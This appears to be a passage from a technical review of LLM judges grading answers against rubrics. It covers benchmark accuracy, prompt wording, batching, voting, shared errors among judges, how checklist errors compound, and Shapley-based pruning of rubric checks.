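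Judges accepted some answers that didn't meet the criterion and rejected some that did. One accepted a table row that described a study's market and main conclusion, although the criterion asked for the study's title, an F-test and industry diversification. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described GitHub's filters for matching public code because the answer didn't call them a necessary safeguard, which the criterion didn't require.

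RuVerBench's high figures apply to criteria that a person can check from the supplied material. RuVerBench removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, and also left out criteria that bundled several conditions. RIFT's experts found such criteria in many rubrics in use.

### Prompt wording, batching and voting

The RuVerBench team tested several ways of running a judge, using six judges and a fifth of the items. In a strict prompt, the team instructed the judge to accept a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding logs, this raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The team concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, although Kimi was the strongest of the six on the logs and its score changed about as much as GPT-OSS-120B's.

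Many of the smaller changes may be noise. A fifth of the coding items is about 169 items, and roughly 29 of those would be unmet criteria. The planning category would have only about three unmet criteria. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the judge's balanced accuracy for planning by 17 points and its overall score by 4.

When each request contained four or five criteria, all six judges lost accuracy on the coding logs, by as much as 35 points. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in each request changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. Batching criteria to save requests therefore looks reasonable for reports but not for long logs. These results are also better evidence than RubricEval's for marking criteria separately, because no judge helped produce the labels.

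Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. The gain reached about 4 points on coding logs and 1 on research reports, and most of it came within three to five votes. Voting helps only where the judge is usually right. Taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy from 90% to 97% on a criterion the judge usually marks correctly, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one it usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on a fifth of the coding criteria, and its score fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

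### Whether judges make the same mistakes

Labels made by consensus are reliable only if judges rarely make the same mistake. RuVerBench compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. The paper considers this surprisingly low and concludes that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion.

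The overlap is still greater than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either of them made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on logs. The actual figures are three to four times as high. A few wrong labels could explain part of this, since judges that marked those items correctly would all be counted as wrong on them.

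*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found much stronger evidence of shared errors. It compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. For each of seven sets of rating-scale criteria, the researchers selected the 12 errors that Jev, one of the decision models, made with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. If errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, even allowing for the wrong answers that each judge tends to give on similar items.

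The 96.0% figure is not a general rate, because it comes from ratings on a scale and from a sample that deliberately included confident errors. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the most confident errors made by the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with the 24.8% expected if errors were independent. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so not all of the errors were clear mistakes, and the judges may have shared a defensible reading.

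Combining judges helped little for the same reason. The median verdict of a panel was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, whichever of the two decision models was on the panel. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of Jev's confident errors.

Shared errors matter for RubricEval's easy set. If four judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a unanimous verdict would be right 99.6% of the time. Pan and colleagues found that unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time, so unanimous errors were about nine times as common as independence predicts. Each of these errors became a wrong label, which probably lowers the scores of judges from the base judges' own companies less than the scores of other judges.

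Higher agreement among judges does not necessarily mean they have become more accurate, either. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On SummEval, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. The SummEval result would have looked like progress on a benchmark that took its labels from the five judges' consensus.

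### How errors add up over a checklist

Small error rates matter more when an answer has to pass every criterion. Suppose a checklist has ten criteria, a correct answer meets all of them, and the judge wrongly marks each as not met 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that the answer passes is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So the judge fails 40% of correct answers, although it is right on 95% of the individual criteria.

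Errors may not be independent, since a judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once. In the most extreme case, it marks all ten criteria wrongly on 5% of answers and correctly on the other 95%. In the middle row of the table, the judge marks all ten wrongly on 2.5% of answers, and its remaining errors are independent.

| Errors across the ten criteria | Correct answers that pass | Average share of criteria marked as met | Standard deviation of that share |
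|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 95% | 7 points |
| Half shared | 75% | 95% | 16 points |
| Fully shared | 95% | 95% | 22 points |

The average in the third column doesn't change, so a test that reported only accuracy per criterion could not tell these judges apart. Which judge is better depends on how the verdicts are used. If every criterion must pass, shared errors do less damage. If the criterion scores are added up, as in HealthBench, independent errors partly cancel out, while shared errors occasionally give a good answer a score near zero. Real judges' errors are probably somewhere between independent and fully shared, since Zhu found that when a judge graded science answers, its errors clustered within individual answers.

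Majority voting helps less when judges share errors. If three judges each have a 5% error rate and err independently, their majority verdict on a criterion is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and 93% of correct answers pass all ten criteria. If the three judges make exactly the same errors, the share of correct answers that pass all ten stays at 60%.

### Correct answers passed and flawed answers caught

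When an answer breaks one of the ten criteria, the judge overlooks the violation 5% of the time, but it may still fail the answer by wrongly marking one of the other nine as unmet. If its errors are independent, it fails about 97% of such answers, some of them for the wrong reason. On a test set in which 90% of answers are flawed in this way, the judge would be right 93% of the time, even though it fails 40% of correct answers.

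Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude 5.5 models judge correct and flawed reports about 12 fictional cloud computing systems with known security problems. A report had to pass every check. With six handwritten checks per system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of correct reports and rejected all the flawed ones. With twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, it still rejected every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of correct ones. Most of the checks that failed correct reports asked for things the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

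Accuracy can hide such a failure. Another generated rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced one. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of correct answers passed and the share of flawed answers caught, or at least balanced accuracy. The two shares are more useful to someone choosing a judge, because wrongly passing a dangerous medical answer and wrongly rejecting a good one have very different consequences.

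The problem also appeared with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked for unsupported claims, Sonnet passed 80.6% of faithful answers without a checklist and 41.2% with ten generated checks. The share of unfaithful answers it caught rose only from 88.1% to 95.0%. When Sonnet was given the same ten checks as a paragraph and made one overall judgment of each answer, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers. So most of the loss came from requiring a separate yes to every check.

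Asgari and colleagues conclude that strictness depends mainly on the rubric and hardly on the judge. With either set of checks, changing the Claude model used as the judge changed the share of correct reports that passed by less than 5 percentage points. But all three judges came from one company, and the reports were artificial. Pan and colleagues found larger differences when judges from different companies scored the same answers from one response model. With the whole checklist in one request and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored the response model at 55% and GPT-4o scored it at 80%. Using separate requests with reasoning narrowed the range among three judges to 62–74%.

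To find out which checks cause the trouble, Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. When every check must pass, the calculation is simple. If *F* is the set of checks that an answer fails, each check *j* receives

$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is because, when the checks are added to the rubric in random order, only the first one that the report fails changes the verdict, and each check in *F* is equally likely to come first. If two checks fail the same report, each gets half the credit if the report is flawed, or half the blame if it is correct. A check should stay if it is the only one to catch some flawed report. A check that gets blame and is never the only one to catch a flawed report is a good candidate for deletion. A check can also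 have a low value because the labelled reports didn't include the flaw it was written to catch.

Models did badly at making these choices themselves. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review and improve the rubrics over several rounds, the models deleted 186 checks. 78 of them had each been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one. Four rounds of review by Opus reduced the share of correct reports that the handwritten rubric passed from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Revising with human labels worked much better in this experiment. After Opus had seen 36 reports labelled pass or fail, one revision of the generated rubric raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to more than 80%, and the revised rubric still caught every flawed report that the old one had caught.
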